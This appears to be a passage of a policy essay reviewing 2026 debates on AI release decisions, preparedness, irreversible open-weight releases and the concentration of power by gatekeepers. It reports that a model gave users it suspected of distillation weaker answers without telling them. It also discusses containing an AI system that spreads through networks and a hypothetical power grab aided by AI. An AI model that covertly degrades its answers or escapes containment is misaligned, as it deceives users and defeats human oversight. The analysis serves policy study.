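Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger case against restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They call restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough in cheap training could undo it. They also point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download many of these tools, and they helped defenders more than attackers. But they admit that such transitions have been painful. For example, when viruses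 and worms began to spread over the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites.

The software comparison is weaker for biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a patch. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to get. Their reply is a good argument for screening DNA orders now, but it is less reassuring about a future model that could also teach the practical skills.

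### Does anyone prepare?

Delaying a release only postpones the harm if nobody uses the extra time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society more resilient as "uneven and largely untested". *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) mentions two that have begun, a US requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders and a programme at Britain's AISI that studies how people use AI. The DNA rule doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, who could include the people it is most important to stop.

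In other areas, governments have moved backwards. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect preparation because it needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. That explains the neglect but also weakens their case, because a cruder policy that governments adopt may do more good than a better one that they neglect.

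Tse and colleagues point out that whether a model's risk is acceptable also depends on how well society can cope when it is released. A developer that withholds a model for six months may therefore be able to release it safely afterwards without changing it. This requires hospitals and power companies to have used those months to prepare, and few developers check whether they have.

Toner doubts that her approach would be enough if AI progressed so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no buffer. She excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

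*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more hopeful about the risk of AI takeover. It recommends preserving the physical means to contain an AI system, however capable it becomes, and preparing society for the harm that an emergency shutdown of infrastructure would cause. If hospitals can work without the internet, for example, a government can more easily switch off a network through which an AI system is spreading. But such measures help only if people notice the danger in time and the system can't stop them from responding.

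### Building the power to act later

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate quickly. They start from the possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, in ways nobody can predict. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger will probably start too late.

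They would spend almost any amount of public money on this. They think so much is at stake that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing could be justified. The measures they list include mandatory reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security against theft and higher pay for government experts. Britain's AISI receives about ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, and they consider even that far too little.

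Winter and Bullock also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions, because fixed ones quickly become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

The events of June 2026 support their main prediction, made that April, that an unprepared government might suddenly regulate clumsily. Officials responding to a jailbreak used an export rule that also locked out Anthropic's own foreign employees. The officials might have found a narrower response if they'd had a tested procedure and an agreed scale for judging jailbreaks.

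One weakness of the proposal is that the ability to act later helps only if there is still time. Winter and Bullock observed that releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. Better information would not help officials prevent such a release if they had no power to stop it. The essay accepts this danger partly because early rules are hard to remove and often target the wrong thing. That is reasonable unless a single release could have permanent effects.

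### Releases that nobody can undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He lists 15 ways governments could lose this ability and rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. But he rates political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections, as reversible.

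His argument rests on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor, while running it takes only a few. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, a government would have to watch every small cluster of chips in the world. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

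If Barnett is right, one release could matter more than any institution, because it would remove the conditions institutions need to work. His broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe.

But Barnett gives developing such a model the same rating as releasing it. Training leaves many copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A decision to withhold the model would therefore come after the first irreversible step. He also rates continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, whether or not anyone releases a model.

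His recommendations are therefore about institutions. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production in few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, and build enough trust between the United States and China for each to inspect the other. He also warns that nobody will be able to see a point of no return in advance. This matches the case in the worked example where the 8 per cent release exists but nobody can identify it, so nobody can choose to block it.

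Barnett wants to keep options open, as do Winter and Bullock, but they disagree about what threatens those options. Winter and Bullock fear bad rules that legislators can't easily remove, and think an international ban on frontier development would be a mistake, while Barnett fears models that nobody can remove. Bad laws have lasted for decades, but people sometimes repeal them, so Barnett's concern should count for more wherever there is a serious chance that a model meets his definition.

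A narrower proposal would give regulators the power to pause deployment of a model that crosses a threshold set in advance. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* compares this to a stress test for banks. The article, published in April 2026, claimed that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. That claim was too strong, because in June the US government forced the company to withdraw two later models. However, officials had to interpret an old law broadly to do so.

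A legal power to pause would do the most good where release is irreversible, as with open weights. The regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. This would deliberately leave out internal use, so the power would not address Barnett's worry about development.

### The danger from gatekeepers

Some critics worry more about who decides on access to a model than about what the model might do. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objects in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) that Anthropic decided by itself which critical infrastructure to defend first. The company will miss things, he writes, and if it misses a flaw in a hospital's software, the harm will fall on people who had no say in the decision.

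Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it gave weaker answers to users it suspected of distillation without telling them. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the switch visible. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

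Withholding a model from everyone outside the company creates a more serious version of this problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin using it to gain power. Coups have usually needed many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but a small group with a capable enough AI system might not need them. A public release would reduce this danger by giving others the same abilities. Laws could also reduce it by requiring that several people share control and that someone outside the company can inspect the records.

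For now, competition limits what any one company could do. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. She worries that this limit could weaken if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a few months would then be a much larger lead.

Governments can also abuse control over access. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Will Rinehart objects to the secret standards behind the US review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that mainly large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

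Other countries have even less influence over these decisions. Anton Leicht notes that many middle powers had planned to get by with models that were merely good enough, but that plan works only if access stays wide and defenders get access before attackers. The Stimson Center expects some of these countries to turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut off their access. They might still face gatekeepers, since China's government also wants more say over releases, as Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers*.

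Taking the decision away from companies can concentrate power further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies that might eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. It concedes that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to just one. Such a project would be easier to inspect than four competing companies, but if its leaders misused it, no other project could match it.

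A gatekeeper's power also depends on what it controls. Control over a fixed ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, gives little power once open-weight models gain the same ability, usually within months. But a company or government that decides who gets each new frontier model can renew its power with every generation. The critics' case is therefore stronger against a permanent system of selective access than against a single short restriction. The Stimson Center, which opposes such a system, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview.

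Clear public rules would make abuse harder, but most preparation doesn't need a gatekeeper. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in open-source software, everyone can install the patch, including people neither Anthropic nor the White House would have chosen.

### How each produces the other

Release decisions sometimes help create institutions. Before April 2026, the Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone. Rinehart recalls someone in national security telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos." Within two months of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, the president signed an order creating a federal review. Anthropic's decision kept one capability scarce for some months, and it also contributed to a policy change that could last for years.

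Without the decision, a similar alarm would probably have come soon anyway, because other developers were only months behind. Mythos may have had a more lasting effect on the form of the review. Under the order, the review measures hacking ability, which had frightened officials, but leaves out biology. If the first alarming model had been able to design pathogens, the government might have built a different institution.

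Institutions also act largely through release decisions. The federal review happens before a limited release, and California requires a transparency report by the time outsiders get a new model. When a law causes a company to delay a dangerous model, the law and the delay both reduce the risk, but adding their effects would count the same benefit twice.

A release decision lasts only as long as the people in charge stand by it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its executives could choose to release the next model with the same faults. A law with an effective regulator would still bind them if they changed their minds. Some institutions, though, are as easy to ignore as an earlier release decision. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits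 to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

Institutions have the greatest advantage over release decisions when a model is never released. A company might keep its most capable research model to itself, without the outside scrutiny that a release brings. Officials could still learn about the model from a required report on internal risks or from a legally protected whistleblower.
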